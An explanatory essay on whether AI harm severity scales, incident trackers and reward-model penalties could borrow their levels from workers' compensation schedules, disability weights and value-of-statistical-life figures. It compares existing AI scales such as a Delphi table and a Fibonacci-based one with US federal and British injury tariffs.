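# Using Injury Compensation Schedules and Disability Weights to Set AI Harm Severity Scales

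## What would it mean to ground an AI harm scale in injury valuations?

An AI harm severity scale ranks the damage that AI systems do, or might do, from least to most serious. Analysts use these scales to sort incidents, testers use them to grade chatbot answers, and developers can use them to decide which outputs to train a model away from. Most people who designed these scales wrote the levels themselves. Other institutions have put numbers on injuries for much longer, some for about a century. Compensation schemes pay set amounts for listed injuries, health statisticians assign weights to disabilities, and safety regulators put a money value on preventing deaths and injuries. Grounding an AI harm scale in injury valuations means building it on some of these existing numbers.

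Suppose a chatbot gives one user bad advice about an infected wound, and the user loses a hand. Another chatbot's advice on storing food makes a thousand users ill for a week. A developer with time to fix only one fault this month has to decide which is worse. Knowing that a lost hand is worse than a week of illness doesn't settle this, because a thousand people fell ill and only one lost a hand. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a formal treatment of harm by AI systems, starts from the same difficulty. The draft of the European Union's AI Act called for weighing both the severity of a possible harm and its probability, but a definition of harm alone doesn't show how to do that, or how to combine the harms of different people.

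### Where the comparisons come in

A harm taxonomy is a list of kinds of harm used to classify incidents or model outputs. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a framework that several later scales adapt. It divides harms into tangible ones, such as injury and financial loss, and intangible ones, such as privacy violations and biased treatment, but leaves severity to future work. In the version Hoffmann and Frase built for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, scraped skin and a death both count as tangible harm. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists more than 66 types of harm and discusses how long each lasts and whether it is reversible, but a bruise and an amputation still fall under the same entry, "Bodily Harm and Injury".

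A severity level, or tier, is one step on a scale that ranks harms from least to most serious. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for instance, has five levels for each of 13 categories of harm. People use these levels to count incidents, and anyone who adds up the level-4 incidents across categories is treating a level-4 financial loss and a level-4 injury as equally bad, whether or not they mean to.

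A reward model is a model that scores an AI system's outputs so that training can favour the higher-scoring ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a standard construction: engineers take a language model, replace the layer that scores every possible next word with one that produces a single number, and train the result on pairs of responses in which one response is marked as better. The training rule, known as the Bradley–Terry loss, assumes that

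P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and the scale has no true zero. Each pair also counts once, whether the worse answer would have cost somebody a hand or an afternoon. If annotators all prefer no bruise to a bruise, and all prefer no amputation to an amputation, the rule pushes the scores equally far apart in both cases. Agreement about which answer is worse stands in for how much worse it is, and those are different things.

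### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only the order of its levels. If a bruise is graded 1, a broken arm 2 and a death 3, the grades rank the three harms correctly, but their averages can mislead. A system that caused two broken arms and a system that caused a bruise and a death would both average 2, although the second did far more harm. Grades of 1, 10 and 10,000 would express the same order but give the two systems very different averages. A ratio scale has a true zero and shows how many times as bad one harm is as another, so its values can be meaningfully added and averaged.

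The lost hand shows why a ratio scale is more useful than an ordinal one. If the user has forty years left to live, the injury means forty years without a hand. A thousand weeks of illness come to about 19 years, so the illnesses are worse in total only if a year of illness is more than about twice as bad as a year without a hand. Checking this takes a ratio scale, which measures how many times worse one harm is than another, because an ordinal scale only ranks them. The comparison also assumes that harms add up across people and across time, which some people would reject.

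Engineers working on self-driving cars faced this problem early. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a simple rule for a car that cannot avoid a collision. For each path, the car multiplies the severity of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the path with the lowest total. Goodall considered the severity function the hardest part morally. He wrote that reducing death, injury and property damage to one number is "problematic for many reasons", but that the car cannot compare paths without some such guidance, which a programmer has to supply months or years before the crash.

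There is still a reasonable case for ranking harms by severity without measuring the distances between levels. *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses only a ranking of severities. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) applies a related method to MIT's incident ratings, measuring how far each kind of harm clusters towards the top of the scale without assigning distances between levels. Of 1,498 incidents rated for direct financial harm, 1,166 were at level 1 and only 10 at level 5. A ranking helps locate the serious cases, but it doesn't determine how many level-4 cases would outweigh those ten.

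How much the distances between severity levels matter depends on the question. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about medical images and withhold an answer when they are unsure. It sorted the questions into three tiers of potential harm, then weighted errors equally, or by 1, 2 and 4, or by 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of the competing methods barely changed, so someone choosing between them could have ignored the distances. The distances did matter for deciding how much work to give the systems. The steepest weights roughly halved the share of work they could take on within a 20% error limit on one dataset, while that share rose slightly on another.

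### Three families of existing numbers

A compensation schedule is an official table that assigns a payment, or a number of weeks of pay, to each listed injury. Many schemes also use an impairment rating, the percentage of bodily or mental function a person has permanently lost. Lawmakers and administrators wrote these tables to settle claims without debating the value of each injury anew.

Disability weights, which come from public health, measure the health a person loses while living in a given state, from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). A year at a weight of 0.2 counts as a fifth of a healthy year lost. Statisticians add these years lived with disability (YLD) to the years of life lost to early death (YLL) to get disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

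Safety regulators work with small risks spread over many people. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That amount is their value of a statistical life (VSL). Regulators can then value an injury as a fraction of the VSL.

The families differ in when they value an injury. After a worker loses a hand to a factory saw, a compensation scheme makes an ex post valuation to decide what the worker is owed. Before anyone is hurt, a regulator makes an ex ante valuation to decide whether a guard for the saw is worth its price, given that each of several thousand workers runs a small risk. The two sums need not match. Disability weights fit neither description neatly, since they measure how much health a person loses in a given state and leave open what anyone should pay to repair or prevent that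 loss. AI developers need ex post valuations to rate past harms in an incident database and ex ante valuations to set training penalties that discourage future ones.

### Order, distances or a common unit

Somebody who proposes to ground an AI scale in these numbers could mean any of three things, and the proposals stand or fall separately.

The most modest approach is to borrow only the order in which injury valuations rank injuries. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) did something similar with a World Health Organization classification that runs from no harm to death. Clinicians used it to grade the harmful next steps that the researchers had planted in medical cases, and the researchers could then see which grades of error the language models were most likely to repeat. This didn't require knowing how much worse one grade was than another. Injury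 tables would rank harms more finely than many AI scales do now. For example, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) each put death and permanent disability together at the top level.

Borrowing the distances is more demanding. If a schedule pays three times as many weeks for a hand as for a thumb, the AI scale would have to keep that three-to-one ratio. Designers currently choose most of their own ratios. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) gives five levels of crash injury the weights 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400, the squares of the factorials, so that a car would strongly avoid the worst outcomes. One person at the top level therefore counts as much as 25 people at the level below. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for reward models that check medical reasoning step by step, weights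 critical steps at 1.0 and minor ones at 0.1. The two scales measure different things, but their spreads of 14,400 to 1 and 10 to 1 suggest how much freedom designers have.

Other designers fit the weights to data. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) tuned the weights in its harm score to predict whether each of 500 prompts was labeled "harmful" or "benign". Such weights are good for separating harmful prompts from benign ones, but they can't show that one harmful prompt would lead to an injury ten times as bad as another.

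The most ambitious version borrows a common unit to measure an injury, an emptied savings account and a wrongful arrest on one scale. Some AI scales already treat different kinds of harm as equivalent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, places severe nonfatal injuries on the same level as financial losses of $10,000 to $1 million. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) starts with numbers of deaths, spaces them using a sequence built from Fibonacci numbers, and converts each step into an equivalent amount of other damage. Money or DALYs could replace the equivalences these scales devised for themselves, but only for the harms those units cover. DALYs measure health loss, meaning reduced functioning of body or mind, which is narrower than welfare loss, meaning that a life goes worse overall. Somebody would therefore still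 have to decide how many DALYs a wrongful arrest is worth.

### The case for borrowing

The best reason to use existing injury valuations is that the AI developer did not invent the numbers. A company that writes its own severity scale can, even in good faith, produce one that makes its products look fairly safe. Official compensation tables and published disability weights are open to anyone, so outsiders can check whether the company applied them properly. Both have also been challenged. Claimants have contested payments under compensation schedules, and health researchers have criticised and revised disability weights, whereas few AI scales have been contested by people with money at stake.

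However, long use is weaker evidence for these numbers than it may seem, because a scheme can run for decades on a bad valuation. But the alternatives have problems too. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which scores medical answers, uses a weight for each of seven dimensions of harm and a threshold of 0.4 for calling an answer critical. Anyone who builds such a scorer from scratch has to justify every one of those numbers. Surveying the public again doesn't yield one neutral number either. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 100 ratings for each of 150 prompts and found that the raters' traits explained systematic disagreement about how harmful a prompt was. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) objects that known impossibility theorems in ethics apply to an AI system that implements VSL or a health-year metric. If so, the objection would seem to apply equally to a developer's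 own single score.

Three objections apply specifically to the borrowed numbers. Using them may mean valuing disabled people's lives less than other people's. Countries may disagree about how bad an injury is, in which case a developer would have to choose one country's rating for users everywhere. And the amount a society pays to repair a harm may be a poor guide to how hard anyone should try to prevent it.

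### Precedents

No published AI harm taxonomy appears to base its severity levels on disability weights or compensation schedules, and no reward model for a language model appears to base its penalties on them. Existing work that combines AI and injury valuation tends instead to use AI to value injuries. *Soppia* (2025) prompts a language model to score personal injury claims on weighted criteria and place each claim in one of four classes, from mild to very severe, with a compensation range for each class. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tests how well models predict the damages that the European Court of Human Rights awards.

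The closest precedent comes from malaria control. In *Novel Exploration Techniques (NETs) for Malaria Policy Interventions*, Bent, Remy and colleagues (2017) had learning agents choose what shares of a simulated population in western Kenya should get bed nets and indoor spraying over five years. For each simulation, they calculated disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) by multiplying the length of every malaria episode by a disability weight and adding the years lost to early death. They then compared the total with what would have happened without the intervention. The agents' reward depended on the cost of each DALY averted. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control* (2021) cited the same calculation for its own reward.

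So disability weights can guide a machine's choices, at least when every harm considered is a health loss from one disease. Even then, the weights did not determine the goal. Bent and colleagues chose to reward a low cost per DALY averted. Under that reward, one agent's best policy was nets for 60% of people and spraying for 4%, which averted 11,800 DALYs at about $29 each. Nets for 69% and no spraying averted 13,000 at about $31 each, and would have ranked higher if the reward had been total DALYs averted.

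## How do current AI harm scales set their levels?

Several AI harm scales grew out of a framework by Hoffmann and Frase. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the framework after annotating about 100 reported incidents. It defines an AI harm by four elements: a person, place or thing that is harmed, a harm that happened or reasonably could have, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The last condition rules out some cases that look like AI accidents. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, but staff had failed to set its brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash was not an AI harm. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 did cause an AI harm, because its model was poor at recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians.

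The framework classifies incidents by how close they came to causing harm, but not by how severe the harm was. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a "harm issue", a fault that could hurt somebody later. The annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones. In one incident, an AI camera filming a Scottish football match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. People could reasonably disagree about whether this harmed anyone, and if so, how much.

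CSET's earlier taxonomy, which remains in the AI Incident Database as *CSETv0*, rated every kind of harm on a single severity scale from negligible to critical. "Moderate" meant that people were injured but nobody died, or that financial, property, social or political interests were "materially affected". Near misses got the same rating as actual harm, so an incident in which a few people almost died could be rated "severe", as could one in which a few people died. Annotators rated 46 incidents negligible and only 6 severe. The definitions did not specify how much financial loss or damage to civil liberties was equivalent to an injury.

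*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a later scale that uses numbers. It has five levels, with measurable criteria for ten harm categories adapted from CSET's, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The levels rank harms within a category, and Mylius does not claim that the same level is equally bad across categories.

### One table for ten kinds of harm

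The fullest published version of such a scale comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts did this over three rounds in late 2025. They spread 100 points across five severity levels for each risk, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels had definitions in ten categories of harm, which MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, sets out in full. Two of the ten columns, in short form, are:

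| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

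On this scale, a user who loses a hand after bad advice from a chatbot has suffered a "minor" harm (level 2). A thousand such injuries would also be level 2, because that level has no limit on the number of people injured. If "casualties" at level 3 means deaths, as the wording of level 2 suggests, one death ranks above a thousand amputations. This may not matter much in a study of society-wide risks, but it makes the scale a poor tool for comparing injuries.

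When a risk could cause several types of harm, the instructions told experts to use the highest level that any of them reached. This makes sense only if each level is equally bad for every type of harm, which Mylius declined to claim. For example, if one AI system enables a fraud that costs its victims $5 million and injures nobody, and another malfunctions and kills one person at little financial cost, both rate 3. If the designers had instead placed losses of $1 million to $100 million at level 2, the fraud would rank below the death.

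An advantage of the highest-level rule is that nobody has to add up levels. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores a medical chatbot's answer by its worst fault because severity is "ordinal, not additive". Its levels have written anchors that draw on existing categories of medication error. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin rates 5, for example, and suggesting an over-the-counter saline rinse rates 1. Treating a level as equally severe in every category is easier to defend there, since every category concerns harm to a patient. But the rule also ignores whatever else went wrong. In the Delphi table, an incident that kills one person rates 3, even if it also loses $5 million and exposes the private data of 900,000 people. The medical paper addresses this by separately reporting the number of risk categories present.

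The Delphi team acknowledged that the same level might not be equally severe in different columns. Their top level puts "authoritarian lock-in" beside more than a million deaths, and they noted that it might belong nearer to 100 million. They thought settling the scale would take a dedicated Delphi study. They tested a draft on six experts, who talked through their reasoning as they used it. The draft started catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but some risks already cost more than that each year, so the team raised the threshold to $100 billion. Level 4 still stops at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. The change was sensible if the top level was meant to be exceptional, but the team didn't make it by asking how much money is as bad as a death, even though it multiplied by ten the loss that the table ranks alongside a million deaths.

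The study averages severity levels, which treats every step between levels as equal. In the physical-harm column, though, the step from 1 to 2 leads to a serious injury and the step from 4 to 5 to more than a million deaths. Averaging can also hide differences in the chance of catastrophic harm. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference may not be real.

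### Ratings by a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies a related scale to real events. Ten of its 13 categories are based on CSET's. The other three, according to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* page, are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and gives each incident a level from negligible to catastrophic in every category. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. Because the model rates incidents one at a time, the tracker misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

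Language models make this affordable, since few organisations could pay people to read every report, but the ratings need checking. Based on early spot checks of the tool, Mylius thought that around 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a person would give. On a five-point scale, a difference of that size is enough for a serious injury to be rated as a death. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on how a report describes events than in those with numerical thresholds.

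The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later, more formal pilot test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports of 10 incidents. The sample had one incident from each of seven risk domains and one more from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers followed the same instructions as the language model and could not use outside information. Each rated every incident on the original ten harm categories, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus, which the team compared with the answers of eight language models.

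Before that discussion, the two reviewers' agreement on severity came to a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31. This statistic compares how much two raters disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the gap between the two levels, so a 2 against a 3 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 4 counts as 9. The chance figure is the disagreement expected if each reviewer kept the same mix of ratings but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so at 0.31 the reviewers' disagreement was 69% of the chance figure. Under a common rule of thumb, a kappa of 0.31 is "fair", the second-lowest of five grades above zero. The same reviewers reached 0.56 when they sorted the incidents by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act.

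Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most ratings. Most incidents probably cause only a few of the ten harms, so most ratings would be at the bottom level, where reviewers can easily agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each give 90 ratings of 1 and 10 ratings of 3. If they match on 88 of the 100, their kappa is only 0.33, because 82 matches would be expected by chance. Squaring the gaps between ratings also treats the levels as evenly spaced, so a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as much as one between 4 and 5.

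The sample is too small to say much more. The margin of error for the imaginary reviewers is about 0.35 either way by a common approximation, so their true agreement could be anywhere from none to substantial. The pilot's margin could be wider, because the approximation treats the 100 ratings as independent. In the pilot they came in groups of ten from the same incident, so a reviewer who misread one report could have got several ratings wrong. The pilot also had only two reviewers, so we can't tell whether the scale was unclear or these two people happened to read it differently. The team cited incomplete reports and differences in the reviewers' experience as likely causes of the disagreement, and it plans a larger study.

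Several language models agreed with the consensus on severity better than the reviewers had agreed with each other. That comparison probably favors the models, because a consensus reached by discussion should be less erratic than either reviewer's first answers and therefore easier to match. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that beat the human figure most clearly, but it had the lowest average consistency of the eight models over three runs on the same incidents, at 69% across all five classification tasks. The pilot also left out the three newer categories. The tracker's ratings may be about as reliable as a person's, but the pilot gives little reason to think that a person's severity ratings are reliable.

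### Using only the order, or starting from deaths

Because of doubts like these, *AI Harmonics* gives up numerical severity scores altogether. It argues that precise scores are often arbitrary and cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently. Its method takes annotated incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection, and measures how unevenly each type of harm is spread across the severity ranks, using a version of the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the order of harm types was robust to changes in the severity ranking and to noise added to the annotations.

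However, the method still implicitly treats the steps between ranks as equal in one sense. The researchers check their measure against the Criticality Index, a cybersecurity tool that averages ranks, and report that simple rescaling converts either measure into the other. An average of ranks changes by the same amount whether an incident moves from the lowest rank to the next or from the second-highest to the highest.

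*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* goes to the other extreme and fixes every distance by formula. Probabilistic risk assessment is the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely rare accidents are and how bad they would be. Each boundary between the AI version's six Harm Severity Levels is a product of Fibonacci numbers, the sequence in which every number is the sum of the two before it. The eighth Fibonacci number is 21, which rounds to 20 deaths, the start of level 2. Multiplying 21 by the ninth, 34, gives 714, or about 700 deaths, the start of level 3. Multiplying by 55, 89 and 144 in turn gives the other boundaries. The full scale, with two of the conversions into other harms, is:

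| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+ | $10 million+ | 300+ |
| 2 | 20+ | $200 million+ | 6,000+ |
| 3 | 700+ | $7 billion+ | 200,000+ |
| 4 | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | 12 million+ |
| 5 | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | 15,000+ |
| 6 | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | Most people cannot earn enough to live |

The distances between levels affect results because the framework combines severity with probability. A 1-in-10 chance of a level 2 event gets the same overall risk score as a 1-in-10,000 chance of a level 4 event. At the lower boundaries of those levels, the expected deaths are 2 and 4 respectively, which roughly agree. If level 4 started at 4,000 deaths, the second figure would be 0.4 and the match would be worse.

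The formula's advantage is that anyone can check it, and checking reveals problems. For the first four levels, one death corresponds to roughly 300 people out of work for a year. Level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work, far fewer than level 4, which must be a mistake. One death corresponds to about $10 million in damage, except at levels 4 and 6, where it corresponds to $1 million or less. The table gives no source for either exchange rate. The designers say the accelerating steps reflect how AI's effects can cascade through society, but they also chose the formula's starting point to give levels of practical sizes. Since the scale begins at one death or $10 million, the lost hand would rarely reach even the lowest level.

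### Injury grades from elsewhere

Product-safety engineers have graded injuries for decades, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) looked at their standards when defining AI incidents. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. It mentions IEC 60950-1, an international standard for information technology equipment that sorts injuries into slight, moderate and severe, but only to illustrate how physical harm can be classified.

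Perset and Aranda themselves define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or "serious harm" to health, or a serious version of one of the other harms, wording that follows the EU's AI Act. An AI disaster disrupts a community so badly that it may not be able to cope using its own resources. Perset and Aranda leave the meaning of "serious" for further discussion and accept that each jurisdiction may define it differently. The lost hand would presumably qualify as serious, but a week of food poisoning could be a serious incident in one country and an ordinary one in another.

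Product safety had more influence on the OECD's next step, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). Its authors collected 88 possible items for an incident report from four existing systems, including the OECD's own portal for product recalls, and kept 29. The framework borrows questions to ask about an incident from product safety, but not a measure of how much worse one injury is than another.

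A scale adapted from road safety comes closer to showing how far apart severity levels are. American police grade crashes on the KABCO scale, where K is a death, A an incapacitating injury, B a lesser injury, C a possible injury and O property damage only. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a modified scale inspired by KABCO to weight incidents involving self-driving vehicles, with a "substantial" incident counting for 10. Only three incidents reached that level, and 96% were negligible or minor. The number of incidents had levelled off, but the weighted monthly total showed a slight upward trend, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

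That trend depends partly on the choice of 10, and KABCO provides no basis for that choice because it ranks a death above an incapacitating injury but does not specify how many such injuries would be as bad as a death. The weights are applied to ratings from another source, which record analysts' views of what each incident meant for national security. The other scales' designers explain which harms belong at which level, and sometimes why a threshold moved, but they too cite no source for how many times worse one level is than the level below it.

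## How do compensation schedules put a number on an injury?

Workers' compensation schemes have to decide how much worse one injury is than another, because each claimant has to receive a definite sum. The Federal Employees' Compensation Act covers US government employees. Its schedule, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, allows 312 weeks' compensation for a lost arm, 244 for a hand, 75 for a thumb and 15 for a little finger. The schedule therefore sets ratios between injuries as well as ranking them. A hand counts about three and a quarter times as much as a thumb, and an arm almost 21 times as much as a little finger.

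### One award, step by step

Suppose an employee who earns $1,200 a week loses an arm at work. The basic rate of compensation is two thirds of pay, here $800 a week, so the award is

312 × (2/3 × $1,200) = $249,600.

A colleague on $600 a week who loses the same arm gets $124,800. An employee with a spouse or another dependant gets three quarters of pay instead of two thirds, which would raise the first award to $280,800. The week counts and both rates were still current in May 2026, when The Postal Record (2026), a magazine for letter carriers, explained them. Payments to high earners are capped at $2,369.72 a week from March 2026, according to the Department of Labor's *Division of Federal Employees' Compensation (DFEC)* (2025), a page of bulletins that the department keeps up to date. At that rate, the award for an arm is about $739,000.

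Awards can also depend on nationality and residence. The Department of Labor's *Performance of Functions; Claims for Compensation under Federal Employees' Compensation Act* introduced a special schedule for federal employees abroad who are neither citizens nor residents of the United States. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), that schedule keeps the 312 weeks for an arm but sets the rate at half of pay, so someone earning $1,200 a week would get $187,200.

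The dollar figure thus depends on both the injury and facts about the injured person. A developer that doesn't know what its users earn, or doesn't think earnings should matter, could use the number of weeks instead. The user who lost a hand after a chatbot's bad advice would then score 244 regardless of income.

An employee who is back at work on full pay still receives the 244-week award, and one who still can't work when the weeks run out can move to ordinary wage-loss compensation, so the 244 weeks are not an estimate of how long the injury keeps somebody from working. Some entries have no week count. For serious disfigurement of the face, head or neck, the law allows at most $3,500, and only if the disfigurement is likely to make it harder to find or keep a job. For the worker on $1,200 a week, that is less than a third of the award for a little finger. The disfigurement limit is fixed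 in dollars and the finger award is set in weeks of pay, so the limit becomes smaller relative to the finger award as wages rise.

### From a limb to a whole person

Most injuries fall short of losing a limb, so somebody has to decide how much of its use the worker has lost. The federal scheme requires an impairment rating under the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, now in its sixth edition. According to The Postal Record, a doctor waits until the worker has recovered as far as possible, identifies the diagnosis, takes measurements such as a joint's range of motion, and looks up the matching percentage in the *Guides*' tables. A second doctor, under contract to the scheme, reviews the result. A letter carrier who earns $40 an hour, has a dependant and has a 50% impairment of one leg would receive $1,200 a week for half of the leg's 288 weeks,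 or $172,800.

Schedules turn small percentages into exact sums. In one Department of Labor case, a worker had a further 2% impairment of each leg. Two percent of 288 weeks is 5.76 weeks, so the two legs came to 11.52 weeks, or $22,726.08 at the worker's rate. The compensation office later decided it had used the wrong date for the end of the recovery, and therefore the wrong rate of pay. It told the worker it had overpaid by $1,347.84, although the impairment had not changed.

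A percentage of a leg can't be compared directly with a percentage of a hand, or with a back injury that has no place on a list of limbs. The *Guides* deal with this by converting each rating into a percentage of the whole person. Burton, Seabury and colleagues, in *The Relationship Between Impairments and Earnings Losses in Multicondition Studies*, give the example of an amputation at mid-thigh, which the fifth edition rates at 90% of the leg and 36% of the whole person. The conversion treats a leg as 40% of a person:

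0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36.

The news organisation ProPublica reports that losing an arm counts as a 60% impairment of the whole person. A few US states multiply the whole-person percentage by a number of weeks set for the entire body. In 1968, Wisconsin did a similar calculation for injuries not listed in its schedule, using its own ratings and 1,000 weeks for the body. A 40% back impairment therefore received 400 weeks of compensation, the same as a lost arm.

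Whole-person percentages look better suited to an AI harm scale than week counts. They cover far more injuries, don't depend on wages, and have a natural zero. But people still chose the 40% and the 60%, and those choices determine how many times worse one injury is rated than another.

### A flat tariff

Great Britain's compensation scheme for victims of violent crime sets injury awards without regard to the victim's pay. The *Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme 2012* (2012) lists standard amounts from £1,000 to £250,000 for physical injuries, mental injuries and abuse, so a cleaner and a surgeon with the same injury get the same injury award. The *Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme 2012 (amended)* has applied since June 2019. Victims who can do almost no paid work may also claim for lost earnings after 28 weeks, but only at the rate of statutory sick pay, whatever they earned before.

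The scheme once worked differently. According to *Compensating deserving victims of violent crime* (2018), the version set up under a 1995 Act broke the link with the damages that a court would award and brought in the tariff. The Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority, which runs the scheme, describes the awards as an acknowledgement of harm and "an important gesture of public sympathy". That is a different aim from replacing income, and some of the distances differ too:

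| Loss | US federal schedule (weeks) | British tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 312 | £55,000 if dominant, otherwise £33,000 |
| Leg | 288 | £44,000 above the knee, £33,000 below |
| Hand | 244 | £55,000 if dominant, otherwise £33,000 |
| Hearing in both ears | 200 | £44,000 |
| One eye | 160 | £27,000 |
| Thumb | 75 | £16,500 |
| Index finger | 46 | £6,200 |
| Big toe | 38 | £6,200 |

Both schedules value an eye at about half a dominant arm. But the British tariff pays as much for a hand as for the whole arm, while the federal schedule pays about a fifth less for a hand than for an arm. The order of injuries also differs, so someone who wanted to borrow only the ranking would still have to choose a schedule. The British tariff ranks a right-handed person's left arm below a leg lost above the knee, while the federal schedule ranks any arm above any leg.

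The two schemes also combine injuries differently. Under the federal schedule, awards for separate parts of the body run one after another, so an eye and a thumb come to 235 weeks. The British scheme pays the worst injury in full, 30% of the second and 15% of the third, and nothing for any further injury on the tariff. The eye and the thumb therefore come to £31,950, although the two full awards add up to £43,500. For paired organs, the tariff pays more than the sum of the separate losses. Losing the sight of one eye is worth £22,000 and losing the sight of both is worth £110,000, five times as much, presumably because losing the second eye's sight leaves the victim blind. An AI harm scale that added up the injuries in an incident would follow neither of these British rules.

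The tariff doesn't value a victim's life. When a victim dies, a single qualifying relative receives £11,000, the same as the award for a lost kidney. This is a bereavement payment, and funeral costs and lost financial support are claimed separately. An AI scale that runs from bruises to deaths therefore couldn't take its top level from this tariff.

The schemes also rank one lost hand and a thousand week-long illnesses in opposite orders. If everyone affected were a federal employee on the same pay and had been harmed at work, the thousand people who fell ill would receive 1,000 weeks of compensation in total, ignoring waiting periods. The person who lost a hand would receive 244 weeks, plus pay for the time spent recovering, so the illnesses would probably cost more. The British tariff has no entry for a physical illness lasting less than 13 weeks, so it would pay nothing for the thousand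 illnesses and at least £33,000 for the hand.

### Where the numbers came from

Nobody seems to know why the federal schedule values an arm at 312 weeks of compensation. The schedule's notes trace its wording to Acts of 1916 and 1949 but don't explain the number of weeks. State schedules have the same problem. In the Iowa case *Gilleland v. Armstrong Rubber Co*, Justice Lavorato quoted Arthur Larson's standard treatise, which describes the origins of the exact numbers as "lost in the mists of early compensation history". Lavorato reluctantly accepted that Iowa's schedule was constitutional, but thought it grossly unfair.

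His example was a 53-year-old man with a 20% impairment of one leg. The schedule gave him 44 weeks of benefits, although he had lost his job of 25 years because of the injury. An earlier Iowa judge had noted that losing a foot affects somebody with a desk job differently from somebody trained only for work that involves standing, walking and lifting. The usual defence of schedules, that they make awards certain and avoid disputes, is a good reason to have fixed numbers but not to prefer these numbers over others.

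Larson also noted that when the American Medical Association re-estimated how much each loss reduces whole-body function, its results differed from the traditional schedules on how severe some losses are relative to others. For example, an arm is worth 8% more than a leg in the federal schedule but 50% more under the association's percentages.

Agreement between schedules is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislatures appear to have copied one another. The D.C. Code lists 312 weeks of compensation for an arm, 288 for a leg and 244 for a hand, the same as the federal law, and New York also allows 312 weeks for an arm. States that did not copy could differ a good deal. The National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws' *Compendium on Workmen's Compensation* (1973) found that an amputated foot brought 139 weeks in Alabama, 173 in Arizona and 250 in Wisconsin. Wyoming and Washington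 paid fixed sums regardless of wages.

The differences are much larger in dollars. For ProPublica's *Workers' Comp Benefits* (2015), reporters calculated the maximum a worker could receive for each body part under 52 sets of rules, and checked their figures with officials, lawyers and judges. In February 2015, the maximum for an arm ranged from $48,840 in Alabama to $859,634 in Nevada, more than 17 times as much. Most injured workers get less than the maximum, and the limits have changed since then. The law firm Kiernan Trebach's *District of Columbia Rate Chart and History 2026* (2026) gives a top rate of $1,852.07 a week, and 312 weeks at that rate would come to about $578,000.

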